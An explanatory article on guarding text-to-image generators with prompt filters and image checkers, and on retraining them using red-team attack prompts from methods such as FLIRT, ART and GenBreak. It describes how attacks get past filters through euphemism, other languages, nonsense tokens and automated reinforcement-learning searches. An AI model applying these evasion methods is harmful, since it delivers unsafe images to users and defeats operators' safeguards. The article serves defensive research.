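# Retraining prompt filters and image safety checkers on red-team attack data

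## How prompt filters and image checkers guard an image generator

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT's image tool. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's products alone generate 4 billion images a week.

Some users request pictures that the operator does not want to make, such as pornography, gore, hateful imagery or faked scenes with real politicians. Most of this is usually called NSFW, short for "not safe for work". Services commonly use two guards to block such pictures. A prompt filter screens the user's text before the generator acts on it, and an image safety checker screens the finished picture before the user sees it.

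Prompt filters and image checkers both make mistakes, and much research goes into finding them. Red teaming means attacking a system, by hand or with an automatic search, to find its failures. For an image generator, this produces attack prompts, which are texts that get an unsafe image past the guards. An operator can then retrain the prompt filter on those prompts. Researchers use detection rates and error rates to measure whether the retrained filter stops new attacks or only the old ones, and how many harmless requests it rejects. These rates are easy to misread without knowing where each guard sits in the system and what information it receives.

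### One request, from text to picture

When a user requests "a dog on a beach at sunset", the prompt filter checks the request before any picture exists. It can use only the text, and the same text can produce quite different pictures on different runs. The advantage of checking at this stage is speed. In *GuardT2I*, a paper on one such filter, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured about 0.06 seconds for the filter and 17.8 seconds for image generation with Stable Diffusion on the same hardware.

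If the filter lets the request through, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, but a rare name may be split into several. The encoder then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Training tends to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so "dog" is close to "puppy" and far from "invoice". The generator receives the embedding rather than the words. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture, using the embedding to guide every step.

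The filter may check the words of a prompt, while the generator works from the prompt's embedding. Attackers exploit this difference by using text that looks innocent or meaningless to a person but has an embedding close to that of a forbidden request.

The image safety checker runs last, after the operator has spent the compute to generate the image. It examines the output directly, so the result is visible whatever trick the prompt used. But intent is hard to judge when the checker receives only the image and not the prompt.

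Company systems add more layers of checks to the same design. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes language models that check the request against policy before it reaches the image system. A separate monitoring model then examines all the text, any uploaded pictures, and the finished image. The April card for Images 2.0 described the first step as "safety classifiers", which suggests that OpenAI has since replaced them with language models.

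### Four ways to build a prompt filter

- A word list blocks any prompt that contains a forbidden word; Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, name Midjourney as a service that uses one.
- A trained classifier learns from prompts that carry the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and gives each new prompt a score.
- A language-model judge is a general model that compares the prompt with a written policy, at a higher cost per request.
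- A filter built on the generator's own encoder works from the embedding that will steer the picture; Latent Guard and GuardT2I are both of this type.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared word lists and classifiers with two image checkers in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. They collected 12,251 prompts and kept 6,432 after removing near-duplicates and any that failed to produce the intended unsafe content on two modern generators. Then they attached one guard at a time to an older version of Stable Diffusion, made two pictures per prompt, and counted the prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture, so a lower count is better.

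| Guard | All 14 categories | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Company logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 84.6% | 73.7% |
| Word list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 22.2% | 2.3% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 62.7% |
| Image checker for NSFW content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 81.6% | 73.7% |
| Image checker Q16 | 51.0% | 83.4% | 36.5% | 72.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 2.3% |

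One of the two image checkers catches most pornography but almost no weapons, while the other, Q16, catches weapons far better than pornography. Neither catches many logos. The text guards look much stronger, and the word list does best, but that result overstates how well word lists work because Zhang and colleagues wrote this one category by category for their own benchmark. They did so because the existing lists missed too much.

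In the attack experiments, attacks that swap forbidden words for made-up strings got past the word list in many categories but did badly against the text classifier, which still detected the meaning. Attacks that hide the subject in metaphor had the opposite result and got past the classifier. The table doesn't measure how often the guards block harmless requests, so a guard that blocked every prompt would get a perfect score of zero.

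*AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and language models write image prompts, shows how such checks handle harmless requests. It used GPT-5.2 as the judge, once on the prompt alone and once on the picture alone. On expert-designed tasks with nothing objectionable in them, the image check flagged no pictures, and the only refusals were five out of 7,200 prompts, all from a single generator. The judges therefore rarely interfered with ordinary work, but the results don't show how many unsafe prompts they would catch, because the tasks produced hardly any.

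### Four kinds of prompt

Suppose, to keep the example clean, that a service forbids pictures of dogs.

An explicit prompt states its subject directly, as in "a dog on a beach". An obfuscated prompt disguises the same meaning through paraphrase, euphemism or altered spelling, as in "man's best friend chasing a stick along the shore" or "a d0g on a beach". An other-language prompt states the subject directly, but in a language the filter may handle badly, as in "un chien sur la plage". A nonsense-token prompt contains a string, such as "vexlo prandit" (an invented example), that is meaningless to people but that the text encoder places near "dog". People rarely find such strings by chance, but automatic searches find them by trying many combinations and checking how the encoder or the generator responds to each.

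An English word list blocks explicit English prompts but misses prompts that use nonsense tokens or other languages. A filter that works from the generator's own embedding should have its best chance on nonsense tokens, because it receives the same information that steers the image. Its performance on other languages is harder to predict. The risk is greatest when the generator works in a language that the filter doesn't cover. If the generator doesn't work in that language either, the attacker mostly gets an image of something else.

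The word list also blocks harmless prompts. It rejects "A hot dog stand on a beach" because the prompt contains the forbidden word "dog", even though it doesn't describe the animal. Harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones are called hard benign examples. Developers add them to a filter's training data alongside attack prompts to teach the filter the difference.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

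A word list gives a plain yes or no. Most other guards put out a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the service blocks the request. Here is an invented filter that scores prompts from 0 to 1, tried on 20 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts:

| Score | Unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
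| 0.1 | 0 | 90 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the filter blocks 16 of the 20 unsafe prompts, a detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), of 80%. It also blocks 2 of the 100 harmless prompts, a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%. An operator who finds four missed prompts too many can lower the threshold to 0.4. The filter then blocks 19 of the 20 unsafe prompts, or 95%, but its false positive rate rises to 10%. That 10% is the filter's FPR@TPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unsafe items.

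AUROC covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The 20 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts in the table form 2,000 pairs. Each of the 16 unsafe prompts at 0.9 outscores 98 harmless ones, and each of the other four outscores 90. The unsafe prompt therefore scores higher in 1,928 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 96.4%.

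One filter with an AUROC of 96.4% still blocks one in ten harmless requests when it is set to detect 95% of harmful ones. Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on 200 sexual prompts that people had written without the obvious keywords, and its AUROC was 91.93%. Catching 95% of those prompts would have meant blocking 35.5% of the harmless ones.

Even a low false positive rate also causes many wrong refusals when traffic is high. People make 4 billion images every week with OpenAI's products. If each image came from one harmless request, a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 40 million wrong refusals a week.

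### Passing the filter is not yet a successful attack

At the threshold of 0.8, four of the 20 unsafe prompts in the invented example get past the filter. Suppose the generator produces harmless images for two of them, and the image safety checker blocks one of the two unsafe images. The bypass rate is 4 in 20, or 20%. The attack success rate, which counts only attempts that pass the guards and yield an unsafe image, is 1 in 20, or 5%.

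A prompt altered enough to fool the filter may no longer describe what the attacker wants drawn. This is one reason why prompts that pass the filter often fail to produce an unsafe picture. When Yang and colleagues attacked their own filter with full knowledge of how it worked, 62% of the attack prompts passed in one setting, but only 25.81% of those produced an unsafe picture, for an overall success rate of 16%. The 62% figure alone would make the defence look much weaker than it was.

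OpenAI found an even larger difference when it tested Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the stronger of the two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the guards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that reached the user. About 78% of the prompts therefore returned a picture, and about 1% returned a forbidden one. The share blocked varied a lot by subject. The guards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, whereas 90.4% of the political ones led to a safe picture.

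OpenAI cautions that these figures rely on labels from an automatic system that can make mistakes, and that they apply to one fixed set of prompts. They may not hold against an attacker who keeps adjusting prompts on the live service. The card also doesn't report how often the guards wrongly blocked harmless requests, so readers can't judge the trade-off between stopping harmful images and refusing legitimate requests.

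Zhang and colleagues checked several older collections of supposedly risky prompts and found that many of the prompts do little harm even without a filter. For I2P, a widely used set of human-written prompts, only 32% of the generated images were unsafe, compared with 74% for their own set. A low attack success rate on such a collection may therefore reflect weak prompts as much as a strong filter. Researchers who want to retrain a filter on these prompts also can't be sure which ones should be labeled "unsafe".

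### Clean training images do not remove the need for filters

An alternative is to remove unsafe images from the training data so that the generator never learns to produce them. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model from scratch several times, changing only the training images. An automatic labeller had flagged 1.2% of their roughly 8 million images as unsafe. Removing all the flagged images only reduced the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%.

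That number comes from a test of 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial, a mix very unlike ordinary traffic. The cleaned model produced unsafe pictures for 1.2% of the 1,000 safe prompts, which is about the level of labelling noise, and for 18.3% of the adversarial ones. The measured unsafe rate also varied with the checker, from 9.2% to 19.3% across four automatic checkers for the same cleaned model.

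In case the labeller had missed many unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection using only pictures that all four checkers classified as safe. The rate fell only to 13.6%. It rose to 23.1% with real photographs from the web, cleaned by the original labeller, so the problem was not limited to training on pictures made by other image generators. Their explanation is that the generator can combine things it learned from harmless pictures into a harmful one. This fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

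Changing the text encoder helped more than stricter cleaning did. An encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%. The benefits of cleaning are also easy to lose, since further training on about 3,000 attractive and entirely safe pictures raised the cleaned model's rate from 16.6% to 25.3%.

In a smaller experiment, Friedrich and colleagues ran 256 of the test prompts through the cleaned model 16 times each, with different random noise. For 57% of the prompts no run produced an unsafe picture, for 2% every run did, and for the other 40% or so it depended on the run. No prompt filter, however well trained, can predict from the text which of those runs will produce an unsafe picture, but an image safety checker can at least examine each result. A filter can, however, block a prompt before the first run, even if the prompt would not have produced an unsafe picture until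 the fifth. Friedrich and colleagues recommend cleaning the data and choosing a safer encoder, then spending the rest of the safety budget on defences against adversarial prompts. They also warn that anyone who downloads a generator and runs it at home can remove the filters.

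## Turning discovered attacks into training data

Each attack prompt needs a "safe" or "unsafe" label before an operator can retrain a filter on it. Finding such prompts has become fairly easy, but labeling them correctly is much harder, and some of them shouldn't be used to train the prompt filter at all.

### The retraining loop

Take the service that forbids pictures of dogs. Its filter recognises the word "dog" and the common breeds, but it misses many disguised requests. One round of retraining has nine steps:

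1. A program writes thousands of prompts, looking for ones that pass the filter and still produce a dog.
2. The generator makes one or more pictures from each prompt.
3. An image classifier, or a person, looks at the pictures and labels the prompt "unsafe" if a dog appears.
4. The developer removes near-duplicates, so that one trick doesn't dominate the data.
5. The developer adds hard benign examples, such as requests for hot dog stands.
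6. The developer fine-tunes the filter, which means continuing its training on the new examples, usually mixed with old ones so that it keeps its earlier abilities.
7. The developer resets the threshold.
8. The developer tests the filter on held-out attacks.
9. The search starts again, this time against the new filter.

Developers can easily skip the threshold step and then misread the result, because training on a batch full of attacks can raise the scores of all prompts, including harmless ones. Suppose that retraining raises the earlier invented filter's detection rate from 80% to 95% at the same threshold, and its false positive rate from 2% to 10%. Lowering the old filter's threshold had exactly the same effect, so the retraining has achieved nothing new. For a fair comparison, the developer sets both filters to the same false positive rate, using harmless prompts that neither has seen,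 and then compares their detection rates.

The test in step 8 needs an attack method that wasn't used to produce any of the training data. Prompts from the same search resemble each other, so a filter can do well on new ones just by recognising their style. Step 9 matters because a retrained filter has gaps of its own that a fixed set of old prompts can't reveal.

### How FLIRT, ART and GenBreak find prompts

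*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) searches for attack prompts with a language model that imitates examples. People write a few starting prompts, and the model writes a similar one. The generator makes a picture from the new prompt, and two image classifiers rate it. NudeNet detects nudity, while Q16 checks for a broader range of unsafe content. If the picture counts as unsafe, the new prompt can replace one of the examples, so later prompts build on earlier successes.

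The same search can favour prompts that look harmless. When Mehrabi and colleagues added that goal in a test on standard Stable Diffusion, the share of prompts that a text classifier labelled toxic fell from 82.7% to 6.7%. The share that produced an unsafe picture fell less, from 93.2% to 53.6%.

*ART* (2024) addresses a different problem, that ordinary users can receive unsafe pictures they never asked for. Its search alternates between two models. A guide model uses the latest prompt and picture to suggest changes that would bring the picture closer to a chosen harmful theme, and a writer model turns the suggestions into a new prompt. Both models were trained on 8,183 prompts from a public gallery of generated images. Text detectors had passed all of these prompts, but image detectors had flagged pictures made from them. After the search, a panel of text judges checks that each new prompt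 reads as safe, and a panel of image judges checks five pictures made from it. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, 56% to 63% of all prompts passed the text judges and led to at least one unsafe picture.

*GenBreak* (2025) trains the prompt-writing model itself. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt and gradually shifts toward whatever scores well. The score rises when the picture is unsafe, when the prompt and picture pass the filters, and when the results differ from earlier ones. It combines these goals because, according to the paper, earlier methods often got highly unsafe pictures only from prompts that filters easily catch. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, guarded by two text classifiers and an image checker, between 81% and 95% of *GenBreak*'s prompts got through and produced an unsafe picture, depending on the subject.

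All three projects present what they find as useful to defenders, but none of them retrains a filter. Mehrabi and colleagues offer their method for evaluating and auditing generators. *ART* aims to make the generator itself safer, so that it depends less on filters, and its main experiments leave the filters out. *GenBreak* comes closest by proposing to fine-tune prompt filters on the prompts it discovers. It argues that varied images would make this fine-tuning more effective, but it reports no experiment that fine-tunes a filter.

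These success rates are therefore a poor measure of how useful the prompts would be as training data. A search can succeed by repeating one trick. In one FLIRT experiment against a lightly safeguarded version of Stable Diffusion, 86.6% of the prompts produced unsafe pictures, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique. A filter trained on the whole batch would be trained on the same few prompts repeatedly and would learn little about other kinds of attack.

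Exact copies are easy to delete, but finding near-duplicates, such as the same sentence with a different colour in it, requires a measure of similarity, commonly a comparison of embeddings. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used this approach in Seed2Harvest, the method they present in *From Seed to Harvest*. They started with 1,000 prompts that people had written for a public red-teaming contest. For each prompt, four language models wrote 20 variants with each of seven attack strategies. The researchers then grouped each set of 20 by embedding and kept the four that differed most. This produced 27,650 prompts in about 12 hours of computing, whereas collecting the original 1,000 had taken months.

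Other developers may not be able to train on these prompts. Quaye and colleagues keep their new prompts private because attackers could use them, and GenBreak's developers ask applicants to identify themselves and explain why they want the prompts. ART's datasets, however, are public.

Even a varied batch of attacks can bias a filter. ART's prompts about hate tend to involve particular countries and religions, and most of its prompts about violence and illegal activity involve particular races. If a filter sees the names of these groups only in unsafe prompts, it may treat the names themselves as unsafe and refuse harmless requests, such as a wedding portrait or a street market. The natural remedy is to add hard benign examples that mention the same groups. Latent Guard's training data, for instance, pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones, and ShieldGemma 2 uses borderline pictures for a similar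 purpose in an image checker.

### The label comes from an image classifier

FLIRT, ART and GenBreak all use software to judge images. Mehrabi and colleagues note that people could do this instead, but prefer classifiers to avoid exposing people to disturbing images. The prompt filter then learns from the image classifier's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

The results of Quaye and colleagues depend heavily on the choice of classifier. They measured an "average attack success rate", the share of generated images that a classifier flags as unsafe. This is looser than the usual attack success rate because the prompt doesn't have to get past a filter. They compared their full set of prompts with the human-written originals and with prompts generated in two simpler ways. One gave the language models an example prompt but no attack strategy, and the other gave them a strategy but no example.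 The second method produced 1,050 prompts, 150 for each strategy.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Q16 | Stable Diffusion's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written originals | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Example only | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Strategy only | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Example and strategy (full set) | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

NudeNet rates the strategy-only prompts as the most dangerous of the four sets and the full set as the least, but Stable Diffusion's checker rates the full set as more dangerous than the strategy-only prompts.

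We should expect some differences between the labels because Q16 also detects violence and hate. But NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's checker both detect mainly sexual content, and the checker does so by comparing each picture with 17 preset sexual concepts. On the strategy-only prompts, one of these two tools flagged 51% of the images and the other flagged 2%, so they labelled about half of the images differently. At least one of them is therefore a poor labeller for this batch.

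Quaye and colleagues suggest that the strategy-only prompts work well in a narrow area such as sexual content. This is hard to reconcile with the 2% from a checker built to find sexual content. NudeNet may instead have flagged many harmless pictures. In the full set, it flagged 36% of the images from sexual starting prompts, but also 31% from prompts about bias and 26% from prompts about violence. The last two rates are high for a nudity detector, though the prompts may have produced nudity whatever their subject. Only human review of the images could settle this, and Quaye and colleagues relied on the classifiers.

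Success rates still vary widely between newer judges. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) reran older search methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and had three systems judge the pictures. FLIRT's success rate was 50.06% when judged by Gemma 3, a general model from Google, 43.36% by LLaVA Guard, a model built for image safety, and 1.31% by SafeSearch, Google's commercial image filter. ART's rates were 45.08%, 34.42% and 1.58%, respectively. FLIRT therefore beats ART on the first two judges but narrowly loses on SafeSearch.

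How much image judges agree also depends on the subject. *ART* had six judges examine 1,185 pictures generated from its violence prompts. Q16 flagged 400 of them, while Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 24. On 1,015 pictures from the sexual prompts, the counts ranged only from 50 to 118. The judges may have flagged different sexual pictures, but their totals at least suggest that they roughly agree on how common sexual content is. The totals for violence differ so much that a filter's training data would change drastically depending on which judge labelled it.

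Part of the difference comes from the people who labelled the judges' own training data. *ART* notes that the labellers for Q16 were mostly in North America, while three researchers from Asia labelled the data for two of the other judges. Quaye and colleagues argue that no single definition of "safe" can exist, because people's values and experiences differ. An operator still has to choose a definition, and if it uses an off-the-shelf classifier as the labeller, it adopts one that somebody else chose for another purpose.

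Searching with the same classifier that labels the pictures also makes its mistakes more common than in ordinary pictures. FLIRT's most effective version keeps the prompts whose pictures get the highest scores from NudeNet and Q16. A picture can score high because it is unsafe or because the classifier is wrong, and the search keeps both kinds. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of everyday photographs may therefore be wrong far more often about pictures selected using its scores.

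One precaution is to check results with a different judge from the one used to produce them. GenBreak checks some of its results with a model that played no part in the training. Ma and colleagues also separate the judge that guides their search from the judges that measure its success, but Gemma 3 does both jobs in one of their three evaluations, so that evaluation lacks an independent judge.

### What wrong labels do to the filter

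Suppose a search finds 1,000 prompts, 400 of which produce harmful images. The labeller misses 20% of those 400 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 600.

| | Labelled "unsafe" | Labelled "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Truly harmless | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

That gives 110 wrong labels. Thirty of them train the filter to block harmless requests, and 80 train it to let harmful ones through. Those 80 are worse than missing data, because leaving the prompts out would not train the filter to accept them.

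An ordinary test may not reveal the damage. If the same labeller also labels the test prompts, a filter that copies all of the labeller's mistakes gets a perfect score, even though its true detection rate on these prompts is 80%.

A simple way to limit the harm is to use the 350 flagged prompts as unsafe examples and discard the other 650. This keeps the 80 missed attacks out of the training data, so the only wrong labels left are the 30 false alarms. The developer has to find safe examples elsewhere, but ordinary user requests are plentiful. The drawback is that the filter learns nothing from the 80 attacks, which may be exactly the kind the image checker also misses.

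A second labeller helps more, though how much depends on how the developer combines the two. Assume that it has the same error rates and that its mistakes are independent of the first one's:

- If a flag from either labeller makes a prompt "unsafe", the number of missed harmful prompts falls from 80 to 16, but the false alarms rise from 30 to almost 60.
- If both have to agree before a prompt counts as "unsafe", the false alarms nearly vanish, but 144 harmful prompts get the label "safe".
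- If people review only the prompts on which the labellers disagree, they look at about 185 of the 1,000. Provided the people judge correctly, about 18 wrong labels remain.

The third option is clearly the best, but its numbers make it look better than it is. Q16 and Stable Diffusion's checker both rely on CLIP, a model that computes embeddings for images and text, so they may well make the same mistakes, and people never see the prompts that both mislabel.

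*ART* used the first rule to assemble its training data, including a picture as unsafe if any of three detectors flagged it. This rule suits a search meant to miss as little as possible, but it suits a filter's training data less well, especially with several pictures per prompt. If a labeller wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures, and a prompt counts as unsafe when any of its five pictures is flagged, about 23% of harmless prompts get the wrong label. In the example above, that would be 136 of the 600 instead of 30.

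ART's control test shows on a small scale how harmless prompts could be mislabeled as attacks. ART took 255 captions of everyday photographs, of which 248 passed the text judges, and generated five images from each. For 16 of the 248 captions (6.45%), the image judges found at least one unsafe image, which ART attributes mainly to the judges' sensitivity. A prompt filter trained on these captions as attacks would learn to refuse descriptions of ordinary photographs.

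Friedrich and colleagues found that many prompts produce an unsafe picture only on some runs, so making only one picture per prompt can miss unsafe prompts. If a prompt produces an unsafe picture on one run in five, even a perfect labeller who sees a single picture will mark the prompt "safe" four times out of five. With five pictures, at least one will be unsafe about two times in three. Recording the share of unsafe pictures and training the filter on that number would be more informative than using a yes-or-no label.

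A prompt's label also depends on the generator that made the pictures. When Mehrabi and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded on standard Stable Diffusion and ran them on its most heavily safeguarded version, only 54.7% still produced unsafe pictures. An operator who switches to a safer generator but keeps the old labels would keep blocking many prompts that no longer produce unsafe pictures.

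FLIRT tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping a share of the classifiers' verdicts during the search. With 5% flipped, the most effective version of the search still succeeded with 89.0% of its prompts, and with 20% flipped it succeeded with 77.6%. This is much less reassuring for training on attacks than for finding them, because the search only needs verdicts that are right often enough to guide it, while a training set keeps every wrong one. Real mistakes also aren't random. A classifier that overlooks a certain kind of violence overlooks it every time, and a filter can learn that consistent gap much more easily than random flips.

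### Choosing which guard to retrain

Even when an image is correctly labeled unsafe, its prompt may not deserve blocking. Under the dog ban, "man's best friend chasing a stick along the shore" is a disguised request that belongs in the prompt filter's training data, because nearly everyone who sends it wants a dog. "An empty beach with no dogs on it" may also produce a dog, because image generators often fail to handle negation, but the user asked for something the rules allow.

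Many automatically discovered prompts are of the second kind. Quaye and colleagues describe two of the seven strategies in Seed2Harvest as typical of deliberate attacks. The other five, which include vague wording and negation, can also occur in normal use. Each strategy contributed about the same number of prompts, so roughly 70% of the full set relies on something an ordinary user might do by accident. ART searches only for such prompts.

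Suppose 1,000 ordinary users send the same innocent prompt, and the generator turns it into an unsafe picture 5% of the time. A prompt filter trained to block that prompt stops all 50 unsafe pictures, but it also refuses the 950 users who would have received a safe one. An image checker with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% stops 40 of the unsafe pictures, lets 10 through, and wrongly blocks 19 safe ones. The image checker is probably the better choice for most subjects, though an operator may prefer the prompt filter where a single failure would be very serious, as with sexual images of children.

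The case for blocking a prompt gets stronger as the share of unsafe pictures it produces grows. If the prompt produces one on 95% of runs, blocking it loses only 50 good pictures per 1,000 requests and saves the computing time for the rest. A developer can sort discovered attacks by running each prompt many times. Prompts that nearly always produce an unsafe picture are candidates for the prompt filter. For prompts that do so only occasionally, the developer can add the unsafe pictures to the image checker's training data, along with safe pictures from the same prompt as hard benign examples.

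*DiSCO* (2026) describes an alternative to refusing requests. The defence checks the first picture and passes it on unchanged if it judges it safe. Otherwise, it rewrites the prompt to steer the generator toward a safe result, so users with innocent prompts could still get a usable picture. But any unsafe picture that the check misses goes straight to the user.

Some discovered failures are not suitable training data for either the prompt filter or the image checker. Quaye and colleagues describe a prompt that mentions only Friday worship and yields nothing but pictures of Muslims, which they count as a harmful stereotype. Not everyone would agree, since Friday is the day of communal prayer in Islam. Even if it is a harmful stereotype, no single picture in the set is objectionable. An image checker that looks at one picture at a time has nothing to flag, and a prompt filter would have to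 refuse a request about worship, so the only sensible place to address the problem is the generator.

Using a discovered attack to retrain the image checker instead of the prompt filter also leaves the labelling problem unsolved. If the service's own image checker labels the pictures, every unsafe picture it misses enters the training data as "safe", and retraining reinforces the mistake. The checker can improve only with labels from another source, such as a stronger model or people. Getting those labels is worth the effort because existing filters still miss attacks. In 2024, *ART* tested some of its harmless-looking prompts on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, and both services returned some unsafe pictures despite their filters.

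## Latent Guard: comparing prompts with a list of banned concepts

A word list has a clear advantage over a trained classifier because the operator can ban a new subject by typing it in. Liu and colleagues designed Latent Guard in 2024 to keep that advantage without relying on exact wording. They give the example of a service that bans pictures of the American president. After an election, the service has to cover a new name, and a classifier would need retraining to do so.

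Latent Guard also uses a list of words and short phrases, which its developers call concepts. But it compares the meaning of each concept with the meaning of the prompt, so it can block "a puppy on a beach" when the list contains only "dog". An operator can extend the list or retrain the part that makes the comparison, and these two updates fix different failures.

### From prompt to decision

When a service that forbids pictures of dogs receives the prompt "a dog on a beach", Latent Guard reuses the generator's own text encoder to produce an embedding for each token of the prompt and of the concept "dog". In the main experiments, this is the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The encoder is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.

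Comparing these embeddings directly works badly. Liu and colleagues tried it on their own test prompts, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 67%, where guessing would get 50%. One problem is that the other words in a prompt, such as "beach", blur the comparison. Latent Guard therefore adds a small trained layer that picks out the tokens most relevant to the concept, using a technique called cross-attention. The layer computes a query Q from the concept, and a key K and a value V from each token of the prompt. It then combines them:

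A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

h(p, c) = AV

Here p is the prompt and c is the concept. QKᵀ scores how well each token matches the concept, and d is the length of the queries and keys, 128 in the final version. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. Softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, so h(p, c) is a weighted average of the tokens' values.

Suppose the scores are 3 for "dog", 1 for "beach" and 0 for each of the other three words. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and three 1s, then divides each result by the total, 25.8. "Dog" gets 78% of the weight, "beach" 11%, and the other words about 4% each, so the resulting embedding is mostly about the dog. The real layer makes 16 such calculations in parallel and merges them. A separate learned step converts the concept's own embedding into a comparable form,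 h(c).

The last step measures the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With a threshold γ, the rule is:

Allow p only if distance(h(c), h(p, c)) ≥ γ for every concept c on the list.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, but this example uses two. If h(c) for "dog" is (1, 0) and the prompt's embedding is (0.9, 0.3), their cosine is 0.95 and their distance is 0.05. With γ at 0.4, the guard blocks the prompt. "A kite on a beach" might have the embedding (0.3, 0.9), which is 0.68 from "dog", so it passes unless it is too close to any other concept on the list.

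These steps add little computation to each request. The layer has 1.3 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 63 million in the encoder. The operator can compute the concept embeddings in advance. Liu and colleagues measured about 1 millisecond per prompt for a list of 578 concepts, not counting the text encoding that the generator needs anyway.

### Training with safe twins

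To train the layer, Liu and colleagues created CoPro ("Concepts and Prompts"), a dataset with 723 concepts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which still uses CoPro as a test set, lists the dataset's seven categories as harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence.

A language model wrote short image descriptions, each containing the exact wording of a banned concept. It then rewrote every description to remove anything objectionable. If "dog" were banned, "a dog on a beach" might become "a kite on a beach". The safe version serves as a hard benign example.

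Each unsafe prompt also has two disguised versions. In the synonym version, the language model replaced the concept with a word of similar meaning. In the adversarial version, an automatic search replaced it with a nonsense string that has nearly the same effect on the encoder. CoPro's 226,104 prompts consist of 56,526 unsafe prompts in three forms each, plus one safe version of each original.

Latent Guard's training set contained 32,528 explicit prompts and their safe counterparts, all based on 578 of the 723 concepts. Liu and colleagues held out the other 145 concepts for validation and testing, and never trained the guard on synonym or adversarial prompts.

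They trained the layer with a contrastive loss, a penalty that shrinks as matching items move together and mismatched ones move apart. For one concept, let s₊ be the cosine similarity to its explicit prompt and s₋ the similarity to each prompt that should not match. In its standard form, the loss is:

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ]

The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. The sum covers the concept's own safe twin, the explicit prompts for other concepts in the same batch, and the twins of those prompts. A batch of 64 concepts therefore gives 127 mismatched prompts for every match.

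Suppose the safe twin is the only mismatch and τ is 0.5. If "dog" starts out equally similar to both prompts, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the similarities to 0.95 for the dog prompt and 0.32 for the kite prompt, the loss falls to 0.25. The layer can lower the loss only by relying on the words that differ, because giving more weight to "beach", which both prompts contain, would not help.

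### Accuracy on familiar and new prompts

Each CoPro test has equal numbers of unsafe and safe prompts. The first three columns use new prompts for the 578 training concepts, and the last three use the 145 held-out concepts.

| Guard | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial | Explicit, held out | Synonym, held out | Adversarial, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
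| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

For the held-out tests, Liu and colleagues added the 145 new concepts to the list but did not retrain the layer. Accuracy hardly changed, which is the best evidence that adding to the list works. However, the same language model generated the new and old concepts in the same way, so the new ones are probably easier to detect than a new kind of subject would be.

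WizardLM-7B, the language model in the table, beat Latent Guard on adversarial prompts. Oddly, its accuracy was 12 points higher on these than on explicit prompts. Both tests use the same safe prompts, so the gain must come from the unsafe half, where the detection rate was 24 points higher. The model may have treated nonsense strings as suspicious, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. WizardLM-7B took 0.383 seconds per prompt, hundreds of times longer than Latent Guard.

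Results on prompts outside CoPro were weaker. Latent Guard's accuracy was 79.4% on Unsafe Diffusion, an existing set of safe and unsafe prompts, and 70.1% on I2P++, which combines I2P with ordinary photo captions. The language model scored 75.2% and 65.0%. An ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier with the same architecture and training data scored 73.7% and 65.4%, so comparing prompts with concepts helped. But Liu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately on each dataset, which probably makes these figures higher than an operator would get on live traffic.

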